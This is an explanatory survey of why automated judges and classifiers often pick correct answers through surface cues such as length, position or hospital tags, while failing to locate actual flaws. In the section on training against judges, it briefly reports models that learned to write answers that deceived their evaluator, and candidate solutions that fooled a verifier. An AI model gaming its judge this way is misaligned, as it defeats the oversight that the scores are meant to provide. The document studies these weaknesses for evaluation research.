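# Automated judges that pick the right answer for the wrong reasons

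## What it means for a judge to be right for the wrong reasons

An automated judge is a system that evaluates another system's output. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) use judges to choose among draft answers, rank models, flag faulty reasoning, and supply the reward when they train the next model. People could do this work, but not at the volume needed for training. Developers came to rely on judges because the judges usually agree with people, or with an answer key, about which answer is better. That agreement reveals little about how a judge reaches its decision. Many judges that pick the better answer do much worse when asked to locate the mistake in the other one, and some researchers take the difference as a sign that the judges rely on superficial features.

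*V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training judges for mathematics, includes two candidate solutions to a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school exercises. Andy lives 50 meters from his school. One day he walks to school, returns home, and then walks to the market, covering 140 meters in total. The task is to find the distance from his house to the market. One solution doubles the 50 meters to cover the trip to school and back, subtracts the resulting 100 from 140, and answers 40. The other leaves out the walk home, subtracts only 50 from 140, and answers 90.

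A judge might compare the two solutions and reject the answer of 90 because its solution is shorter, with one line of arithmetic instead of two. The judge's *verdict*, its final output, is correct, but the *flaw* in the solution, the missing walk home, played no part in it. Length is a *surface cue*, a feature that correlates with an answer's quality but doesn't determine it. Solutions that skip a step are often shorter, but a rule that relies on this correlation is a *shortcut*, and it fails when the correlation doesn't hold. If the wrong solution had two more lines, one restating the question and one converting 90 meters into 0.09 kilometers, the same judge would choose it.

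### The judges in use and what they learn from

A reward model is a judge that scores outputs so that developers can train other models on the scores, or select outputs by them. The plainest kind, the scalar reward model, takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, give the standard formula, which goes back to a 1952 model of preference by Bradley and Terry. If answers A and B receive scores s_A and s_B, then

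P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the answers people chose, and the only feedback for each pair is which answer won. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the most common type of reward model.

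In mathematics, the label can come from an answer key instead of a person. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) compiled the GSM8K problem set, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the key. They then trained a judge, which they called a verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. They noted that this procedure also marks some solutions correct that reach the right number through bad reasoning. Such *right-answer flawed solutions* are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by the open models of the time. The experts found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

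Process reward models address this by scoring each step of a solution instead of the whole. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of those probabilities is the score for the whole solution. A three-step solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.16 overall, and the step scores show that the model rated the third step as probably wrong.

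Human labels at that level of detail are expensive, though, so many developers generate them automatically. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the usual method, Monte Carlo estimation. A model finishes the solution eight times from a given step. In one version, the step counts as correct if any of the eight attempts reaches the right final answer. Suppose the model starts from the faulty subtraction in Andy's problem, corrects the error in one of the eight attempts, and reaches 40. The faulty step is then labeled correct in the training data. The label measures the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, not whether the step itself is correct. So a judge can score individual steps and still have learned indirectly from final answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports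 that current models of this type often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, partly because most steps in their training data are correct.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate something. It may score one answer on a scale, compare two answers, or grade an answer against a reference solution. The sample scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis, then a score from 1 to 10. Developers also train language models, called generative reward models, specifically for this role. The training seldom checks the written analysis, even though it looks like an account of how the judge reached its verdict. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, the judge receives +1 if its final verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not, regardless of its analysis. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making Evaluation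 Explicit Is Not Enough* that the model can choose a winner by length or style and then write judgments that support the choice.

Training on verdicts does not force a judge to use shortcuts. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that labels every step and the whole solution, but is rewarded only for the label on the whole. Where getting that label right depends on following the steps, the reward favors written analyses that follow them. But if a shortcut works on the training data, the reward does not discourage it.

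Classifiers are the oldest kind of judge. They learn from labeled examples to assign each item one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for an X-ray, or "correct" or "flawed" for a solution. A monitor does similar work on a running AI system, reading what the system writes or does and flagging what looks wrong. Many monitors are LLMs with a prompt, so the categories overlap.

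### How selection and localization are scored

Judges commonly choose between answers in two settings. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the one it considers better, so random guessing is right half the time. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same question, and the one the judge scores highest becomes the output. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, used 100 answers per problem.

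*Selection accuracy* is how often a judge picks the best of two or more candidates. In Andy's case, a judge scores one point for choosing the answer of 40 and none for choosing 90, so the judge that counts lines gets the point. Averaging these scores over many such choices gives the judge's selection accuracy. In best-of-N, evaluators usually grade the chosen solution by its final answer alone, as Lightman and colleagues do, so a judge also gets full credit for picking a flawed solution with the right answer. When a judge evaluates one item at a time, the corresponding measure is its *verdict accuracy*, the share of items it labels correctly.

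Best-of-N scores are hard to interpret without reference points, because they depend on the candidates as much as on the judge. Zhang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from one model across seven sets of mathematics and science questions. On average, at least one of the eight was right for 74.7% of the problems, so no judge could have scored higher. Choosing the most frequent answer, without a judge, scored 66.2%. The first three process reward models they tried scored between 64.4% and 65.5%, slightly worse than choosing the most frequent answer.

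*Localization accuracy* is how often a judge correctly identifies the location or nature of the flaw in items known to contain one. In written solutions, the usual target is the *first error step*, which *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) defines as the first numbered step that asserts something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics involved, or an earlier part of the solution. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error, but a false claim made along the way does. The target is the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution wrongly computes x as 2 and then does faultless algebra with that value, it is unclear whether the later steps count as right or wrong, and annotators would disagree about them.

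An item from Zheng and colleagues' test set shows how the scoring works. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which the cosine of n degrees equals the cosine of 568 degrees. The right answer is 152. The solution's first step uses the fact that the cosine repeats every 360 degrees, and its second correctly reduces 568 to 208. The third step wrongly equates the cosine of an angle with the cosine of 180 degrees minus that angle, missing a change of sign. The fourth correctly equates the cosine of −28 degrees with the cosine of 28 degrees, but the solution is already heading for the wrong answer, 28. A judge that names the third step scores one point for localization. A judge scores nothing if it names the fourth step, even though it has correctly found the solution to be flawed, or if it passes the solution as sound.

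Studies differ in how they report this. Yeadon and colleagues give the share of flawed solutions in which the judge both flagged an error and correctly named the step containing it, which is localization accuracy in the sense used here. Zheng and colleagues' main figure also includes solutions without errors. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so it drops sharply if either is low, and a judge can't score well by finding fault with everything.

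How a judge identifies a step depends on its type. Researchers can ask an LLM judge directly. For a process reward model, they set a threshold and take the first step that scores below it; *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a probability of 0.5. A scalar reward model returns one number for the entire answer, so it cannot identify a step. Anyone who suspects that it relies on a shortcut has to test it another way, such as by altering the answers and checking how the score changes.

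The *localization gap* is how far localization accuracy falls below selection or verdict accuracy. Both accuracies need to be corrected for chance before they are compared, because a random guess is much less likely to pick the right step out of eight than the right answer out of two.

### Why ordinary tests miss a shortcut

The general idea is older than LLM judges. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under more challenging conditions. Its example is a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appear in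 other positions, because it has learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

Nothing in the training data showed that this was wrong. At least three rules fit the pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The test set meant to expose a bad rule is usually a random part of the same data, so it contains the same correlations and all three rules pass. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs pictures on which they give different answers. Collecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that large real-world datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

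Suppose a judge must pick the correct solution in each of 100 test pairs, and in 90 of them the correct solution is also the longer one. A judge that always picks the longer solution scores 90%. A judge that checks every calculation but gets one pair in ten wrong also scores 90%, so this test can't distinguish the two. On a second test, where every flawed solution has been padded until it is longer than the correct one, the length judge scores zero and the careful judge still scores about 90%.

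Some cues lie outside the answers, such as the order in which they are listed. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of best-of-N selection for questions about videos, found that judges too weak to tell the candidates apart tended to favor the options listed first, a bias that was absent above a certain level of ability. Some apparent skill at selection may therefore come from the order of the list, although the study's correlation between weakness and bias depended heavily on a single weak model.

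### Why the reasons matter when the verdict is right

A judge's reasons matter mainly because judges are rarely used only on answers like those in their test sets. If they were, a shortcut that is right nine times out of ten on the test would be just as accurate in use, and that may be good enough for a quick ranking of similar models.

Judges meet new kinds of answers, and a rule about length that works for school arithmetic may not work in medicine or law, or for a model that writes at length about everything. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe that research on overseeing advanced AI has focused mostly on whether judges make the right yes-or-no decision, and far less on whether they find the real problem when they reject a flawed solution. Recchia and colleagues argue that without knowing this, we can't be as confident that a method will work on harder material.

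The other reason is that the answers change in response to the judge. This happens mildly even in best-of-N selection, because a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a wrong answer that happens to suit the judge's weaknesses. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that results with their smaller verifier improved as the pool grew to 400 candidates and then began to decline, which they attributed to solutions that fooled the verifier. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the model it judged was still remarkably effective, and suspected that it often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the work thoroughly.

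Training applies the same pressure much more strongly, because a model rewarded by a judge will drift toward whatever the judge scores highly. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model trained this way, describes using LLM judges to reward qualities that no program can check, such as completeness and style, and keeping automatic checks wherever a task allows them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained smaller judges to agree with a strong model that stood in for the truth. Some of these judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and others did not. On a fixed test set, the two groups agreed with the strong model to a fairly similar degree. The researchers then trained new models against each kind of judge. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher scores from those judges, while their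 scores from the strong model began to fall. The strong model did give high scores to the models trained against reasoning judges, but only because they had learned to write answers that deceived it.

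## What a gap between selection and localization can and cannot prove

A judge that detects the flaw in a solution can both reject the solution and name the flaw. If a judge rejects most flawed solutions but rarely names the flaws, something other than detecting the flaw must explain many of its correct rejections. A surface cue is one possible explanation, but some others are no reason to distrust the judge.

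### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a judge compares a sound solution with a flawed one of k steps, then names the step where the flawed one first goes wrong. With probability g, it detects the flaw, picks the sound solution and names the right step. The rest of the time it follows a surface cue, which leads it to the sound solution with probability c, and it names one of the k steps at random. Its selection accuracy S and localization accuracy L are then

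S = g + (1 − g)c

L = g + (1 − g)/k.

If a judge picks the sound solution 80% of the time and names the flawed step 28% of the time on 10-step solutions, the equation for L becomes 0.28 = g + (1 − g)/10, so g is 0.20. The equation for S is then 0.80 = 0.20 + 0.80c, so c is 0.75. If the model is right, the judge detects the flaw in one item out of five. In the other four, it relies on a cue that leads to the sound solution three times out of four, and that cue accounts for three quarters of its correct choices.

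Solving the equation for L in general gives

g = (L − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The usual correction for guessing subtracts the chance score and divides by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. With two answers to choose from, the chance score is 1/2, so the correction turns a selection accuracy of 0.80 into 0.60. Subtracting the corrected localization score of 0.20 leaves a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.52 from the raw scores.

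In this model, the corrected gap equals (1 − g)(2c − 1), the share of flaws the judge misses times the cue's advantage over a coin flip. A judge that detects 20% of flaws and flips a coin for the rest scores 60% on selection and 28% on localization. The raw scores are 32 points apart, but the corrected gap is zero, as it should be for a judge that uses no cue.

The chance level can be higher than 1/k. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) replaced one step in each of 450 correct mathematics solutions with a plausible but illogical version, always choosing a step between 30% and 90% of the way through. In a 13-step solution, the median length, that range covers steps 4 to 11, so a judge that had learned the pattern would guess right one time in eight instead of one in 13. A safer baseline is the best score anyone could get without reading the solution, for example by always naming the most common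 position.

False alarms complicate the comparison when a judge evaluates solutions one at a time. In Mittal and Arike's tests, o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, flagged 94.2% of the altered solutions but also 40.4% of the originals. If it would have flagged the altered ones at that same 40.4% rate without detecting the inserted error, the correction for guessing gives (0.942 − 0.404) / (1 − 0.404), or 0.90. That is more than 20 points above the model's localization accuracy of 68.0%. Mittal and Arike instead subtract the false alarm rate, which gives 0.54, less than the localization accuracy, so the gap seems to vanish. The figure of 0.90 makes for a fairer comparison because false alarms on sound solutions lower the subtracted score but don't affect localization, which counts only flawed solutions.

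### Scoring verdict and location together

Averages don't show whether a judge gets the location and the verdict right on the same items. For the judge in the worked example, the model predicts the following counts per 100 items.

| | Named the right step | Named a wrong step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the sound solution | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Picked the flawed solution | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

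In 20 of the 26 items in the first cell, the judge detected the flaw. In the other six, the cue led it to the right solution and it then guessed the right step. The judge gave a correct location for 26 of its 80 correct choices, a share of 0.325.

The totals alone don't determine that share. With the same 80 correct choices and 28 correct locations, the first cell could hold anything from 8 to 28 items. If it held 8, the judge would have named the right step in all 20 cases where it chose the flawed solution. Locating a flaw and still choosing the solution that contains it is a different fault from following a cue, and would call for a different remedy.

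The row of wrong choices also provides a check on the model, which assumes that a judge that detects the flaw chooses correctly. Under that assumption, the locations a judge names after a wrong choice should be no more accurate than guesses, which here means about 2 correct out of 20. If a study found 8 out of 20, the judge would seem to be locating the flaw in some cases and still choosing the wrong answer, and g would no longer describe either its choices or its explanations. Readers can't make this check when a study reports only the two averages.

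### A judge without shortcuts can produce the same numbers

Now imagine a judge that uses no surface cue. It detects the flaw in 60% of items and flips a coin for the other 40%. When it detects a flaw, it names the right step only 40% of the time. Its selection accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. Its localization accuracy is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.28. All four cells of the table are the same as before.

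So even the full table of verdicts and locations can't distinguish this judge from one that relies on a shortcut, although only the shortcut judge would get worse if the cue stopped predicting the right answer.

A judge can detect an error without locating it. Suppose a page of algebra concludes that x = 3 solves the equation 2x + 5 = 13. Substituting 3 gives 11, so the solution contains a mistake. That check is sound, but it doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Finding the step takes more work, and a judge that did the check correctly may still fail to find it.

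People show the same gap. In one test, Recchia and colleagues gave programmers a programming problem, a proposed program, and an argument about whether the program works. The programmers rejected 91.6% of the bad arguments, but their explanations of what was wrong matched another expert's only 59.6% of the time. The best models scored about the same on explanations (60.6% and 59.9%). Recchia and colleagues suggest that the low scores may simply reflect how hard it is for evaluators to describe errors consistently. A gap in a judge's scores means little until someone has measured the gap for careful people on the same items.

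One way to test whether a judge found the search difficult or relied on a surface cue is to show it which step to check. In a separate experiment, Mittal and Arike showed o4-mini either the altered step or the original, along with everything before it, and asked whether the step followed. It rejected 92.0% of the altered steps and only 10.4% of the original ones. When it had to search the whole solution, it named the altered step 68.0% of the time. It could evidently recognize many flaws that it failed to find, but this doesn't prove that its verdicts on whole solutions were based on those flaws.

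False alarms may explain much of the remainder. All three judges in the study tended to name a step that came too early, and Mittal and Arike think they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. A rough calculation supports this. The inserted errors are, on average, about 60% of the way through a solution. o4-mini's false-alarm rate is 40.4%, so if its false alarms are spread evenly through a solution, about 24% of solutions have one before the real error. Taking 24% off the corrected detection rate of 0.90 leaves 0.68, which matches the observed localization accuracy. The same calculation comes within two points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and is about six points too low for GPT-4.1. The close match for o4-mini may be partly luck, but a judge that flags correct steps too often can produce a gap of this size without any surface cue.

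Solution length offers another way to test whether the gap comes from searching or from a cue. Longer solutions are harder to search, so a gap that comes from searching should widen with length, even after correction for chance, while there is no particular reason to expect this if the gap comes from a cue.

### Ambiguous labels and badly worded prompts

Sometimes the judge names a reasonable location for the error, but it differs from the one in the answer key. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators agreed much more often on whether a solution contained an error than on which step it was in.

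Recchia and colleagues estimated how much this matters for a set of flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. They gave a model the correct solution and the flawed one, told it which was which, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched an expert's 73.8% of the time, which is a rough ceiling for any judge without that help. On the same flawed solutions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 95.8% as flawed but named the expert's error in only 53.4%. About half of that 42-point gap lies above the ceiling. The 95.8% also overstates how well the model can tell flawed solutions from correct ones, since it rejected 62% of the correct solutions too.

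If ambiguity causes a gap, the gap should shrink on items where several annotators independently chose the same step. The wrong steps the judge picks should also tend to be ones that some annotator chose. Neither should happen if the judge used a cue to select the answer and then guessed the step.

Another common remedy is to give credit for near misses, but this also raises the score expected from guessing. In Mittal and Arike's data, when o4-mini flagged an altered solution, it named the exact step 72% of the time and came within two steps 79% of the time. In a 13-step solution, a random guess lands within two steps of the error 38% of the time. Corrected for chance, o4-mini scores 0.70 on exact matches and 0.66 when near misses count. GPT-4.1 also gains nothing from the looser standard, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 does clearly better under it. Most of the misses were therefore not small disagreements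 about where an error begins.

The prompt can also cause the gap. In the problem about Andy's walk to the market, the flawed solution leaves out the walk home, but its one line of arithmetic, 140 − 50 = 90, is correct. A judge told to find the first wrong calculation will find nothing to report.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how much the wording matters for omissions like this one. They used written explanations of moral judgments about situations shown in pictures. They damaged some explanations by deleting a step that the conclusion depended on, and others by adding a contradiction or an invented detail. They then tried three prompts for the judge:

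| Prompt | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | False alarms on undamaged explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| The same task, with definitions of the three error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| An added instruction to check for missing premises | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Adding the definitions more than doubled the share of omissions the judge caught, with no increase in false alarms. The judge must already have been able to notice most of the missing steps, because a judge without that ability could have caught more of them only by objecting more often to everything. The instruction to look for missing premises partly had that effect. These figures measure whether the judge noticed an error, not whether it identified the right place, but a poor localization score could also result from missing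 definitions rather than a lack of ability.

Repeating the test matters as well as rewording it. When Park and colleagues ran the check five times per item, the judge identified omissions in 28.4% of runs but caught 42% of the omissions at least once. They describe their detection rates under the plain prompt as "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mittal and Arike, who used a single prompt for each task, likewise warn against concluding from their results that a model can't do something. Trying several prompts, with undamaged items as a control, would show how much of a gap comes from the instructions. A judge that relies on length or formatting should gain much less from rewording, because a new prompt doesn't make the sound solution longer or better formatted.

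### Comparing answers instead of checking the steps

A judge can choose correctly by solving the problem itself. In Andy's case, it would work out 40, see that the other solution ends in 90, and reject that solution without reading the reasoning. This isn't a surface cue, because the wrong final answer is what makes the solution bad, but it doesn't tell the judge where the mistake is. In the worked example, a c of 0.75 could mean that the judge solved half of the problems in which it missed the flaw and guessed at random on the rest.

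*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models were worse at locating errors in students' solutions than at solving the problems, even when given a correct solution. They did better when the reference was a corrected version of the student's own work, and smaller models improved the most. This makes sense if the models were comparing texts. A standard solution may take a different route from the student's, leaving only the final answers to compare, whereas a corrected version matches the student's work line by line up to the mistake.

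Flawed solutions with right answers help distinguish judges that compare answers from judges that rely on surface cues, such as length. A judge that only compares answers will pass these solutions about as readily as sound ones, because the answers match. A judge that prefers longer solutions will treat a flawed solution of a given length the same way whether its answer is right or wrong. Yeadon and colleagues report that access to the correct answer helped judges flag solutions with wrong answers but showed no sign of helping them flag flawed solutions with right answers, which points to answer comparison.

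Researchers can also sort the test problems by whether the judge can solve them. If the judge compares answers, its verdicts should be accurate on the problems it can solve and close to chance on the rest. If it relies on length, it should do equally well on both groups, unless length is a better guide on easier problems.

Comparing answers is safer than following a cue in one respect, because a change of style won't fool the judge. But it fails on problems too hard for the judge, and it can't catch bad reasoning that reaches the right result. These are serious weaknesses in a judge meant to supervise a more capable model.

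### Knowledge a judge can't put into words

People often recognize things they can't explain. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of telling cats from dogs, which is easy at a glance, although it's hard to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. Similarly, a judge might respond to a real flaw without being able to describe it.

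Saunders and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, made an early attempt to measure this. They trained language models to answer questions, estimate the probability that an answer is flawed, and write critiques that point out a flaw. The same model learned all three tasks, so any difference in performance between them couldn't come from one model having more knowledge than another. Most of the answers were short summaries of some aspect of a text, and human labelers assessed their quality.

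The researchers needed to compare detecting flaws, which they called discrimination, with describing them. They did it by using both abilities to choose between answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. For the discrimination score, the researchers keep the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
3. For the critique score, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how valid and how serious each critique is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious problem.
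4. They compare the quality of the answers kept by the two methods.

If discrimination picks better answers than the other method, the model can apparently recognize that some answers are worse without being able to explain why. Both methods choose between two answers, so random guessing has the same chance of success in each. That avoids the problem of comparing tasks with different odds, such as guessing which step is wrong and guessing which of two answers is better.

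On summaries, discrimination did better than critique by about the same margin in small and large models. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved the critique score, but critique still seemed to fall short of discrimination. Discrimination also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must make every clause of a formula true. A critique of a 3-SAT answer names a clause that is false.

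On other tasks (adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words and answering reading-comprehension questions), the models instead did better at critique than at discrimination. Taken at face value, this would mean they could describe flaws they couldn't detect.

Saunders and colleagues suspect that the scoring was responsible. On these tasks, a program with access to the right answers checked every critique. A model could name a digit with little confidence, and the program would act on the critique only if it was correct. Suppose one of two answers is flawed, and the model finds a real error in it 60% of the time. The program rejects the flawed answer in those cases and never accepts a critique of the sound one. If a coin flip decides the other 40%, this method picks the sound answer 80% of the time. Discrimination has no such check. Saunders and colleagues expected the reversal to disappear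 if the model had to estimate for itself whether its critiques were valid, but they didn't test this.

The result on summaries is also open to doubt because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, the model might recognize a particular labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have problems. This surface cue would produce the same advantage for discrimination as unspoken knowledge would. It can't explain the result on 3-SAT, where no labeler wrote the answers.

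A test that accepts only written explanations would fail both a judge that detects a real flaw but can't describe it and a judge that responds only to style. Editing the answers could distinguish them. Repairing the flaw while keeping style and length the same should raise the answer's score if the judge detects the flaw, but make little difference if it responds to style. Researchers can also look in the judge's internal activations for knowledge of the flaw that is missing from its explanation.

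### When the judge names the right flaw

Correctly locating a flaw doesn't show that the flaw caused the verdict. In Andy's problem, a judge could reject the answer of 90 because the solution is short, then identify the missing walk home when it has to explain the rejection. Its localization score would be perfect even though its verdict came from the length. One way to test this is to restore the walk home and correct the answer to 40. A judge that rejected the original solution for that flaw should accept the corrected one.

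Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, ran a comparison of this kind with pairs of medical notes that differ by one sentence. In their example, the incorrect note names the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an illness, and the correct note names *Haemophilus influenzae*. They gave 15 language models one note at a time and asked each model to cite its evidence and then say whether the note contained an error.

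Many models flagged both notes in a pair as containing an error. When they did so on the main English test set, the evidence they cited from the erroneous note included the faulty sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a random pick. An evaluator who looked only at the erroneous notes would have seen a correct verdict, usually supported by the correct location. But in 38% of these failed pairs, the models cited the relevant sentence in both notes, calling it an error even in the correct one. A sentence that names the cause of an illness is a natural place to look whether or not it is wrong, and Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the models may partly have been citing whatever stood out.

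This also shows that correcting for random guesses has limits. A better baseline for these notes is how often the judge cites the same sentence when nothing is wrong with it.

The models tended to give both notes in a pair the same verdict. Suppose a model flags 60% of the erroneous notes and clears 50% of the correct ones. If its verdicts on the two notes in a pair were unrelated, it would get both right in 30% of pairs. Zhang and Beheshti compared the actual figure with this expected one for every model on each of four test sets. The actual figure was lower in all 60 cases and averaged 73% of the expected figure. This suggests that the models were responding largely to the text the notes shared rather than to the sentence that differed.

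Thirteen of the 15 models got both notes right less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from coin flips on the evenly balanced test sets. These were fairly small models with published weights. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model that Zhang and Beheshti tried on one test set, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, but this was also below the 47.1% expected from its accuracy on each note separately.

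## Classifiers that give the correct label while looking in the wrong place

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans became famous in Germany for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the people around him, who unknowingly gave the answer away through small movements. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans could no longer answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

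Hiding the face removed the cue without changing the arithmetic. Researchers use the same method to study classifiers, but they first have to work out which cue to remove.

### Tracing a label back to the pixels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, to recognize horses, cars, trains and other things. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. Both did very well on the test photographs of horses.

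To see what each label rested on, the researchers made *heat maps*, pictures that show how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and passes it backward through the network, one layer at a time. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit adds up signals from the layer below. If z_ij is the signal that unit i sends up to unit j, and R_j is the part of the score that unit j has received so far, then unit i receives

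R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j.

If a unit holds 0.8 of the score and got signals of 3 and 1 from two units below it, it passes 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Each unit adds up the shares it gets from the units above it and divides the total the same way, until the whole score has reached the pixels. The pixel values therefore add up to the classifier's output.

On horse photographs, the neural network's heat maps were brightest over the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest over a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried such a tag, which was distinctive of that category. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When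 they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

The edits are better evidence than the heat map, which only suggested where to make them. But the edits don't show that the tag explains most of the classifier's success, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Grouping the heat maps by similarity revealed other strategies, including looking for a horse and rider and looking for the wooden hurdles of a riding course.

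The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed more sound than the other classifier. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In airplane pictures, the padding was mostly a plain blue that continued the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had earlier looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. A person who inspects maps one at a time can easily overlook a faint pattern along the border, especially in a picture that also contains an airplane.

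### X-ray classifiers at new hospitals

A classifier that depends on a tag may fail at a different hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH, or both, then tested each network on new patients from the same source and on patients from elsewhere.

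They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources combined, but 0.815 in Indiana.

The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai training data and 1.2% in the NIH data. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore gets an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. That rule is useless within a single hospital, and the network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined test to 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Much of the network's combined score evidently came from telling the hospitals apart.

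Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps often highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Another network could always tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only when they went back to the images.

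The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis. It used five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each of two hospitals and a pneumonia rate of 5% overall. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals differed from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from these sources | AUC in Indiana |
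|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals, while its performance in Indiana fell. Someone who chose among the five networks by the usual test would pick the one that did worst in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise, but the drop was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets.

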